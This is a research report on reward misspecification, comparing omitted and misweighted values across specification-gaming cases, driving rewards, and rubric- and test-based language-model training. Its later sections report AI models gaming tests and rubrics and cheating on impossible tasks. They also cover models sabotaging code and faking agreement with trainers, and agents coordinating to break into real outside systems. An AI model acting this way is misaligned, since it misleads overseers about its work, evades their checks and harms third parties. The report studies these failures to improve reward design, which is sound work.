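In the middle column, the loss is greatest when the evaluation covers about a third of the dimensions, and then falls. Wang and Huang's conclusion requires something like the last column, in which the reward stays equally strong as it depends on fewer things. That may well describe training in which a single score drives all the learning, but their axioms do not include this assumption.

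They also reject the obvious remedy, an evaluator that gives the whole piece of work one score, arguing that a single number carries only one dimension of feedback, so *K* = 1. This confuses the number of scores with the number of things a score depends on. In the courier example, the owner's true utility is a single number, speed plus twice safety, and a courier paid by it would ride as the owner wants. A single score need not omit anything, though it makes it harder to see why a piece of work did badly.

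### Reward models as prices

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested related ideas by training small language models. The proxy was a *reward model*, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one is better. The researchers compared it with a "gold" score, the average of two larger reward models, which stood in for true quality. They treat the language model as a firm and the reward model as its regulator, and call any reward without matching quality *rent*. Their *capture index* is the share of the gain in proxy reward that the gold score does not match:

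capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score)/(gain in proxy reward)

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen language model and a Llama language model against a reward model from each family. By the end, the index ranged from 41% to 66%. The gold score levelled off but hardly fell. They attribute this to a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the optimisation pressure.

The two reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they rewarded different things. The researchers asked each language model about roughly 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and towns, and also asked it 300 ordinary factual questions.

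| Language model | Reward model | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers factual questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

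The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to answers with confidently stated details, and the language models trained against it learned to make up such details. Those trained against the Llama reward model learned to avoid answering, typically by explaining how to look the answer up.

Neither reward model checked facts, so both omitted accuracy, in this report's terms. Sycophancy, here meaning adopting a user's wrong suggestion, did not grow, because neither reward model gave extra reward for it. Accuracy fell furthest where a rewarded behaviour replaced answering, from 35% to 2% in the last row. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account, in which an unrewarded task is neglected to the extent that rewarded work displaces it.

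Reward scores did not always predict what training would produce. Before training, the Llama reward model scored the Llama model's invented answers 0.56 standard deviations above its honest admissions of ignorance, but training with that reward model cut invented answers from 95% to 30%. One possible explanation is that evasive answers, which the comparison left out, scored even higher. Anyone using Wang and Huang's index before deployment would face the same problem, because it can measure only the behaviours that somebody has thought to list.

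Wang and colleagues also tried restoring the missing information part of the time. In these "audits", they replaced the proxy reward with the gold score for a random sample of answers and fined answers that the reward model had greatly overrated. They varied how often they audited but kept the expected fine constant. They then had two other language models judge the resulting answers against the starting model's answers.

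| Training reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Proxy, no audits | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers audited, large fine | 67.2% |
| 5% audited, medium fine | 70.9% |
| 20% audited, small fine | 71.4% |
| Gold score for every answer | 75.7% |

Auditing a fifth of the answers achieved about half the improvement of using the gold score every time. Rare, severe fines did little, partly because a few heavily fined answers dominated each training update. Auditing 5% of answers without any fine reached only 68.0%, so most of the benefit at that rate came from the penalty rather than the extra information. The experiment used only the Qwen model with the Qwen reward model, and all the trained models had between one and two billion parameters, so the best audit rate for a large system could be quite different.

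## Do recorded failures come from missing values or from wrong weights?

In most published cases of specification gaming, the reward left something out, measured something badly or included something it should not have. Few cases were caused by a wrong weight on something people value. But people collect these cases because they are striking, and a wrong weight usually makes behaviour worse without making it bizarre. When researchers examined the rewards themselves in work on self-driving cars, they found badly wrong weights in nearly every one they could check.

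### Eight documented cases

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people who built them. Every case in the table except the bicycle comes from that collection. The last two columns are this report's own classification, based on the reweighting test, which checks whether new weights on the existing terms would make the intended behaviour score highest.

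| Case | Reward | Behaviour | Would new weights fix it? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Hitting targets | Circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets | No | Omitted value (finishing), plus a spurious term |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying out of the seekers' sight | Ran away forever behind a wall they carried | No | Omitted value (staying in the play area) |
| Fusion reactor | Keeping the plasma under control | Used coils in a way that strained the machine | No | Omitted value (mechanical strain) |
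| Bicycle | Progress towards a destination | Rode in circles | Yes | Spurious term |
| *StarCraft* battles | Damage to enemies' health and shields | Let shields recover, then damaged them again | Yes | Spurious term |
| Robot claw | A human judge's approval | Hovered between the camera and the object | No | Mismeasured value |
| *Pokémon* | Seeing new screens | Watched animated flowers and water | No | Mismeasured value |
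| *NetHack* | Game score for kills, gold and descent | Stayed on the early levels killing monsters | Partly | Wrong weights, plus an omitted value (winning) |

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that the score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* does not directly reward progress around the course. The trained boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. A higher weight on targets would earn circling even more points, and a weight of zero would make finishing score no better than anything else. If the game had also given points for finishing, a large enough weight on those points would have solved the problem, and the error would have been a misweighting.

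The hide-and-seek agents played in an area without edges, and the hiders had a head start. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and back away behind it indefinitely, so the seekers never saw them. The reward depended only on whether the hiders stayed hidden, so changing the weight on that term would not have kept them in the play area. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving.

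In the fusion case, researchers trained a network to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place inside a real reactor. The network succeeded partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. A human engineer would have avoided those coils without being told, which may be why nobody had included the strain in the reward. The team then removed the coils from the network's control, which protected the omitted value without giving it a weight.

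The two spurious terms are easier to fix. Suppose an enemy unit in *StarCraft* has 100 points of health and 100 of shields, and only the shields grow back. The agents earn 200 points once for killing it, but if they spare it, they can earn another 100 each time its shields recover. If shield damage earned nothing, they could gain at most 100 points from the unit, and only by killing it.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1998 bicycle simulation as an example of a reward that an agent can collect by riding in circles. Circling can only produce a net reward if the reward for moving closer to the destination is larger than the penalty for moving away. As long as arriving is also rewarded, setting the reward for progress to zero makes riding to the destination the best policy.

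People trained the robot claw by watching short video clips and choosing the one that looked closer to success. They saw the scene from a single camera, so a claw in front of an object looked like a claw holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped people see depth.

The *Pokémon* agent earned a reward whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had already seen. Its designer wanted it to explore, but it stayed in the starting town, where moving water and flowers kept producing screens that earned the reward. The agent moved on after the designer raised the threshold for how much a screen had to differ. That threshold was part of how novelty was measured rather than a weight, and doubling or halving the reward for new screens would have left the agent where it was.

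The *NetHack* failure comes closest to ordinary misweighting. To win the game, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carry it back to the surface. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top and killed monsters. More weight on descent would have sent them deeper, which is part of what the designers wanted. But no combination of weights on kills, gold and descent rewards an agent for climbing back up with the amulet.

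None of the eight cases is simply a wrong weight on something people value. Half of the *NetHack* case comes closest.

### Simulator bugs

Some of the best-known exploits involve neither error, because the reward was right and the simulator was faulty. After the researchers fenced in the hide-and-seek agents, the seekers learned to stand on boxes and "surf" over to the hiders' shelter. The physics engine let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall. Seekers should find hiders, and hiders should keep ramps away from seekers, so neither the list of values nor their weights needed correcting.

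Dharna and colleagues also separate flawed rewards from flawed environments, but they classify some cases by how researchers fixed them. In another *StarCraft* experiment, agents learned to leave the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, so the reward rose. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary. If they had penalised the agents for leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues would have called it a flawed reward.

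A more stable criterion is whether the behaviour would still be possible if the simulator worked as its makers intended. Running away across an endless field would still be possible, but surfing on a box would not. By this criterion the *StarCraft* case is arguably an omission, because the game transferred control just as its programmers intended. The researchers wanted the agents to do the fighting themselves, but the reward for winning did not require it.

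The distinction matters when someone repairs the system. A penalty for surfing on boxes would stop the exploit in the simulator but would be useless to a robot in a real room, where the exploit does not exist.

### Why catalogues contain so few wrong weights

Neither the cases in the table nor the catalogues they come from are random samples of failures. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* and call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Victoria Krakovna's often-cited online list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, is for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". According to a later note on the list's Alignment Forum copy, publicity had brought in new submissions, so the list also depends on what readers choose to send.

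The rule against suboptimal solutions excludes most cases of wrong weights. Doubling the weight on meals, for example, left the restaurant's owner only 5% worse off. The owner might never notice that loss, and nobody would submit it to a list of remarkable failures.

Designers also remove many wrong weights before anyone publishes the results. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe this as the typical way experts design rewards that give an agent frequent feedback. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular exploits in the driving research they surveyed, and suggest that this tuning may be the reason.

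Harmless omissions, like the colour of the couriers' bicycles, also go unrecorded. The catalogues therefore show that omissions can produce absurd behaviour, but not how often either error occurs or how likely each is to do harm.

### What a crash costs in driving rewards

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and examined ten in detail. They calculated which outcomes each reward function favours, without waiting for an agent to misbehave. In one of the ten, collisions were impossible. For each of the other nine, they compared reaching the destination, crashing halfway, and never leaving the parking space.

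Seven of the nine reward functions score the crash above staying parked. One of these is for a racing video game and has no penalty for collisions. Its error is therefore an omission, though road safety is not a fair standard for it. The other six penalise collisions, but far too little. The table shows how far a car must drive to gain enough reward to offset each penalty, at the speeds Knox and colleagues assume.

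| Reward function | Points per metre | Penalty for a collision | Distance that earns it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator, 2017 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.02 millimetres |
| City driving, 2020 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 metres |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 9.8 | 10 | 1 metre |
| City driving from camera images, 2018 | 36 | 100 | 2.8 metres |
| Motorway driving, 2019 | 1.35 | 10 | 7.4 metres |
| City driving with a motion planner, 2020 | 0.45 | 50 | 111 metres |

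These figures leave out related penalties, such as those for leaving the lane. A crash also ends the trip and forfeits the reward for the remaining distance, so arriving safely scores more than crashing under all six functions, and a perfect driver would do best. The weights matter for imperfect drivers, and all of these agents are imperfect while they learn. A car that crashed halfway through every trip would still earn more by driving than by staying parked.

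A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favour unsafe driving. In an example from UT Austin lecture slides, a successful trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash loses 50. A car that crashes on a tenth of its trips averages 4 points per trip, so the reward favours driving over staying parked. This remains true until the crash rate reaches one trip in six.

Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the two reward functions that ranked the trips correctly. If *p* is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked are equally good when

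score for staying parked = *p* × (score for success) + (1 − *p*) × (score for a crash)

One of these functions rewards a car for crossing a junction. A successful crossing scores 0.8, staying put until time runs out scores −1, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. The break-even value of *p*, the probability of crossing successfully, is 83.5%, so a car that crashes slightly less than once in every six crossings scores higher on average than one that stays put. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so that crash rate is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

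The other function, for driving among pedestrians, breaks even at one collision every 1.02 kilometres. (The paper's appendix gives the score for a crash here as −515.71, but its final figure follows from about −2,342, which is what the reward formula produces.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash when they are over the legal alcohol limit. Under the pedestrian reward, the more cautious of the two, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often would be acceptable. For the junction reward to require even the drunk teenagers' level of safety, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

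These are clear cases of misweighted values. The designers knew that crashes mattered and included them, but with weights that were wrong by factors of thousands. The errors went unnoticed because a car that learns to drive but sometimes crashes looks like one that needs more training.

The designers had a practical reason for choosing small penalties. Early in training, an agent crashes constantly, and if it loses 180,000 points each time, it may learn to stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but object to solving it by changing the reward that defines the task, because a penalty low enough for a beginner to learn from may understate how bad a crash is. They suggest raising the penalty gradually to its proper level as the agent improves.

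The same survey found other kinds of error. Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, steering straight or overtaking. These rewards are spurious terms, and they can discourage good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes can make a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian. One team reported that its racing car took poor lines through corners because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

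Knox and colleagues also warn about overlapping terms. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs counts damage to the car twice. Each weight may look reasonable by itself, but together they overweight damage relative to, say, injuries to pedestrians. A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), sorts driving objectives into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, and lists the way designers combine them as one of the field's continuing weaknesses.

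Knox and colleagues studied research prototypes, most of them in simulators, and had to assume route lengths and speeds for many. Different assumptions would change the distances in the table, but hardly enough for a penalty worth a few metres of driving to be adequate.

### An experiment with nine faulty rewards

Comparing the two errors fairly requires introducing both on purpose and measuring the results. Pan and colleagues did this in 2022 with the nine proxies classified earlier, which cover traffic control, COVID policy, an Atari game and insulin treatment. They trained agents on each proxy, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and checked whether larger agents scored worse on the true reward.

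| Error | What the proxy got wrong | Proxies for which true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighted value | Acceleration, lane changes, health costs, smooth movement | 1 of 4 (lane changes) |
| Omitted value | Political cost, cost of treatment, roads away from a merge | 3 of 3 |
| Mismeasured value | Velocity in place of commuting time | 1 of 1 |
| Spurious term | Penalty for shooting | 0 of 1 |

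Seven proxies are too few to conclude that omissions are more dangerous than misweightings, though the results point that way. All three omissions did harm, as did one of the four misweightings. If the four harmful results had fallen at random among the seven proxies, they would have included all three omissions 11% of the time.

Another result in the same paper weakens the contrast further. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent on the Atari misweighting for longer, its true reward rose at first and then fell. The summary lists this proxy as harmless because larger agents did no worse than smaller ones. If we count it as harmful instead, chance alone would produce a contrast at least this strong 29% of the time.

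The acceleration proxy is doubtful too. In a separate test of ways to detect bad policies, one of the researchers labelled 7 of the 10 policies problematic, rather than acceptable, for the misweighting on the road with a merge. The paper does not specify which misweighting this was, but it was probably acceleration, since lane changes matter most on the other road, where four lanes narrow to one. If acceleration and the Atari game both count as harmful, three of the four misweightings did harm, and a contrast at least as strong as the contrast that remains would arise by chance 57% of the time.

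Comparing the labels even suggests the opposite conclusion, though this comparison is no more reliable than the first. Across the two traffic misweightings, 16 of 22 policies (73%) were problematic, compared with 15 of 29 (52%) for the omissions of political cost and of roads away from the merge. But the researcher left out ambiguous policies and judged each of the rest relative to others in the same setting, so a problematic policy in one setting may be better than an acceptable one in another.

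More proxies of the same kind would not settle the question, because Pan and colleagues chose both the weights and the values to omit. In the earlier farm example, a wrong weight did no harm until it put barley ahead of wheat. The researchers could presumably have made any of their misweightings more harmful by reducing the weight further, until it reached zero and became an omission. The values they chose to omit were ones that an agent could sacrifice for a higher score.

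A better experiment would train agents with one weight set at different levels, for example its correct level, a half, a tenth and a hundredth of that, and zero. If most of the harm appeared only at zero, omission would be a distinct danger in that setting. If most of it already appeared at half the correct weight, the designer would have to worry about wrong weights as much as missing values.

The experiments show more clearly what each omission did. Agents that ignored political cost learned to impose COVID restrictions before hospitals filled up. This kept both infections and average restrictions low, so the agents did well on the two values in the proxy. The political cost came from restricting people who could see no sign of an epidemic.

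In the insulin experiment, larger agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger agents' extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the patient. Pan and colleagues assumed a patient who needs the cheapest treatment, but a richer patient might prefer the safer one.

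### Sudden drops

For four of the nine proxies, true reward dropped sharply, rather than gradually, when agents reached a certain size and switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts *phase transitions*.

The clearest example is a task in which agents control a self-driving car merging into traffic. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average velocity. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

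Suppose 20 cars are on the main road and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 cars average 18 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 20 metres per second, and the average across all 21 is about 19. Not merging therefore raises the proxy score by about 6%, even though the passenger in the waiting car never gets home.

The drop is sudden because there is no useful compromise between merging and stopping. A car that merges hesitantly slows everyone down and scores worse than one that merges smoothly or stops. An agent therefore gains nothing by moving slightly towards the exploit, and designers who test only smaller agents see no sign of the problem. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from the behaviour of smaller models is not enough to keep larger ones safe.

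DeepMind (2020) similarly argues that even when a reward is only slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one can end up closer to what the designer wanted.

Dharna and colleagues describe a *NetHack* task that rewarded agents for reaching the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. Agents trained with a stronger method were recorded as succeeding 40% of the time, an unprecedented rate, because they had found a trick that earlier agents had not. They stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations. This made the monsters around them change appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle, which the success-checking program counted as reaching the Oracle.

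In Pan and colleagues' experiments, sudden drops occurred with one misweighting, two omissions and one mismeasured value, so a sudden drop does not show which kind of error caused it. The insulin proxy omitted a value and did harm without any sudden change.

Greater capability can also help. In the Atari game, where the agent flies a plane and scores by destroying enemies, Pan and colleagues added a penalty for shooting. Larger agents shot less but flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so the spurious term did no harm. (Some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.)

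### Harm despite a positive correlation

Checking whether a proxy rises and falls with the true reward does not reliably catch a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues ran each agent 30 times and measured the correlation between the two scores, once very early in training and once when the proxy score was highest. The correlation was lower at the later point but usually still high. Only the proxy that rewarded velocity in place of short commutes had a negative correlation, but others also did harm.

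This can happen because the correlation is measured across runs of the same agent, while training selects between different ways of behaving. Suppose the bicycle shop pays its couriers for speed alone, and busy streets lower both speed and safety by one point.

| Riding style | Streets | Pay (speed) | True utility (speed + 2 × safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | Quiet | 7 | 21 |
| Brisk | Busy | 6 | 18 |
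| Reckless | Quiet | 10 | 12 |
| Reckless | Busy | 9 | 9 |

Within either riding style, pay and true utility are perfectly correlated. But a courier who switches from brisk to reckless riding earns 3 more points per trip and lowers the owner's true utility by 9.

The correlation is somewhat informative. In Pan and colleagues' results, proxies with a very high correlation did no harm, and the one with a negative correlation did the most harm. But a moderately high correlation is weak evidence of safety, especially when it comes from an agent that hasn't yet found the exploit. The shop's owner would learn more by asking which way of riding pays the most and whether anyone should ride that way.

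## What happens when a language model's reward leaves something out?

The behaviour that earns the most reward is harder to work out for a language model than for a bicycle courier, because every question has countless possible answers. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each answer the model tries. A learned reward model predicts which answers people would prefer. For code, a program can run tests and report whether they pass. With a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, a second language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the score is those criteria's share of the total weight.

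All three methods lose information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods can give the same score to answers that differ in ways people care about. For example, a check on the final result gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument that reaches the right conclusion.

### Judge error and incomplete rubrics

A model can score well on a rubric without answering well if the judge mismeasures what the rubric values, crediting criteria that the answer doesn't meet. But even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would not penalize an answer for getting worse in ways the rubric leaves out.

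In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They did one training run in each domain with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not affect training. On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

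At regular intervals, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

| Domain | Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

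The judges' most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. They also gave credit for statements that the answer only implied. In medicine, larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge at a rate that was about the same and also grew, so the problem was not limited to small models.

### Better by the rubric and worse overall

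Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for harm that remained even with a strong judge. They had the panel compare the model's answers before and after training on 500 questions from the medical run with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The same three models made both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal.

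The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Meanwhile, the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Most of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, so adding a paragraph might earn credit and would rarely lose any. The model had to give up conciseness to mention more, and conciseness fell the furthest, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem suggests it would. It could fall only so far, because training limited answers to 2,000 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 8,000 characters.

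Omission only partly explains the decline. The rubrics gave 8.6% of their weight to criteria against errors and unwanted content, so some of these qualities had a small weight rather than none. Safety looks more like a mismeasured value. The rubrics rewarded disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, and the model went from meeting 26% of those criteria to meeting 60%, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

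As the model met more of the criteria that asked for content, it made more false claims and its factual correctness score fell, but the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed. The rating scale counts errors, with a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more. If a tenth of the claims were false, an answer with 20 claims would get a 5 and an answer with 50 would get a 1. The trained model may have been about as reliable per claim as before, but a patient who reads the longer answer still ends up with more false beliefs.

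The instructions for the judges without the rubric probably made the result more lopsided. Their prompt included the five qualities in the table, an instruction to pay special attention to factual errors, and a rule that a long list with several mistakes should score lower than a short, accurate answer. No doctors compared the answers, and the researchers trained only once in each configuration. They also didn't add the missing criteria and train again, so the experiment can't establish that the gaps in the rubrics caused the decline.

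The effect was also smaller on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions, where the same trained model lost only 0.24 points of overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight to penalties, but this can't explain why the answers deteriorated less, because the model never trained on those rubrics and the panel rated quality without them.

Comparing the runs gives a rough idea of whether judge error or incomplete rubrics did more harm. With the weak judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. If the two harms add up, judge error caused more than half of the decline under the weak judge in both domains, and the incomplete rubrics caused at most the rest. A designer with a weak judge would have gained more by replacing the judge than by completing the rubrics.

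### Rewards that check only whether tests pass

A coding reward that depends only on tests omits everything the tests don't check, such as whether the code is readable or whether the model followed instructions about how to do the work. It also mismeasures correctness, because an incorrect program can pass, for example by exiting early and reporting success before any test can fail.

When a model can solve a problem, an honest solution and a cheat receive the same reward. The rewards differ on problems that the model can't solve, including those that nobody could solve because the tests contradict the instructions. Suppose 5% of the training problems are impossible. A model that solves the rest honestly and admits that it can't solve these scores 95%, while one that cheats whenever it is stuck scores 100%. Training therefore favours cheating, although a cheat never receives more reward than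 a real solution. The reward omits the value of honestly reporting failure, and because it has only one term, there are no weights to correct.

Developers use impossible tasks to measure how often a model cheats. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

| Impossible task | Instruction | Opus 4.6 cheated | Mythos Preview cheated |
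|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problem | None about cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problem | Do not cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | None about cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Do not cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less, but it still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems after being told not to. These rates come from tasks that can't be completed honestly, so they exaggerate how often the models cheat in ordinary work. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) that models cheated in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

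Cheating of this kind also appears during training. An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 used a classifier to search the training of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, or roughly one in a hundred of all training episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check for the violation.

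The flagged rate did not rise during training, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the rewards were not directly encouraging such reasoning. The evidence is limited because the classifier could catch only what the model wrote down, so a model that broke the same constraints without mentioning them would have looked like an improvement.

### Whether cheating spreads to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, examined whether the harm from a model gaming its tests extends beyond coding. The researchers first taught a model about several cheats by training it on text in which 1% of the mixture was documents describing them, such as invented papers and blog posts. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in training Claude Sonnet 3.7 and that were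 vulnerable to these cheats.

As the model learned to cheat, its scores for misconduct rose on every evaluation at once, including those unrelated to passing tests. thezvi reports in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that the model cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its trainers' aims, and tried to sabotage software, including the study's own code. Further safety training with ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

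This makes omission potentially more serious than the theorems suggest, because they concern the outcomes of maximising a particular proxy, but none of the coding tasks rewarded sabotage. The model carried something it had learned from a faulty reward into situations where that reward did not apply. A designer who estimated the harm from how bad the code could get would have missed most of it.

But whether the misconduct spreads depends on more than the omission. In another version of the experiment, the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct disappeared. The tests omitted the same things in both versions, so the difference must come from how the model had learned to regard cheating. Perhaps a model that repeatedly does what it understands to be forbidden becomes more likely to do other forbidden things.

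Anthropic chose tasks it knew were vulnerable and taught the model the cheats beforehand. The study therefore shows that misconduct can spread, but not how often it does in normal training. It also didn't test a misweighted reward for comparison. A model might learn to ignore a rule with too small a penalty in much the same way as a rule with no penalty.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during similar tests. The models were told they had no internet access,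 but a configuration error had left them connected.

In each test, an agent had to obtain a secret string from a target computer. The score for OpenAI's test depended only on the string, so harming outsiders along the way did not lower an agent's score. Avoiding harm to outsiders was therefore an omitted value.

That doesn't settle whether it was missing from the agents' training objective. A test measures a model after training, and neither company has published the rewards it used in training. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. Anthropic looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning in its most serious case and did not find a single one.

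### Was harm to outsiders missing from the objective?

The best evidence for an omission comes from the content of the training tasks. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, where no real outsider can be harmed. A reward can still penalise simulated harm if its designers think to include it. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model called reckless or dishonest behaviour acceptable because its surroundings were simulated. In the most serious incident, it repeatedly gave the same justification while attacking real systems.

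Anthropic had also prepared training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and the model earned its reward only by accepting failure. It left these out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such tasks. The average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Adding reward for respecting limits therefore probably helps. But it would help whether the original reward gave such restraint no weight or too little, so the result doesn't show which was the case. The experiment also measured the model's reasoning, not its attacks.

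Other evidence suggests the models gave some weight to staying within limits. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the incident, changing what the model could see.

| Change | Share of replays in which the model engaged the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| More evidence that the company was real | 67% |
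| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An explicit instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

A model that cared only about the secret string would have had little reason to respect the notice. The failure of the model that did respect it was closer to recklessness about a question it could have checked. Mythos 5 was harder to deter, and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

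Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". The reward could still have left out a value that the agents knew about, just as a courier paid only for speed may know that the owner cares about safety.

A rival explanation is *reward-seeking*, which OpenAI defines as a model forming a picture of its grader and acting on what it believes the grader rewards. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and they judged that 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it. A reward-seeking model ignores whatever it thinks the grader won't check, even if its training never involved an outsider it could harm. It could have learned this from ordinary coding tasks with tests that were easy to game.

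Anthropic tested this idea in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on tasks where it could cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight released Anthropic models never did. On this account, the cause is still an omission, but it is in the tests that failed to penalise cheating.

Reward-seeking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though the experiments were likely to ruin their own scores. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have applied a useful habit in a setting where it did harm. If so, the failure would be closer to giving cooperation too much weight than to leaving harm out of the reward.

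Flaws in the tests made the problem worse. The creators of the benchmark that OpenAI used estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running, which no change to the reward would have fixed.

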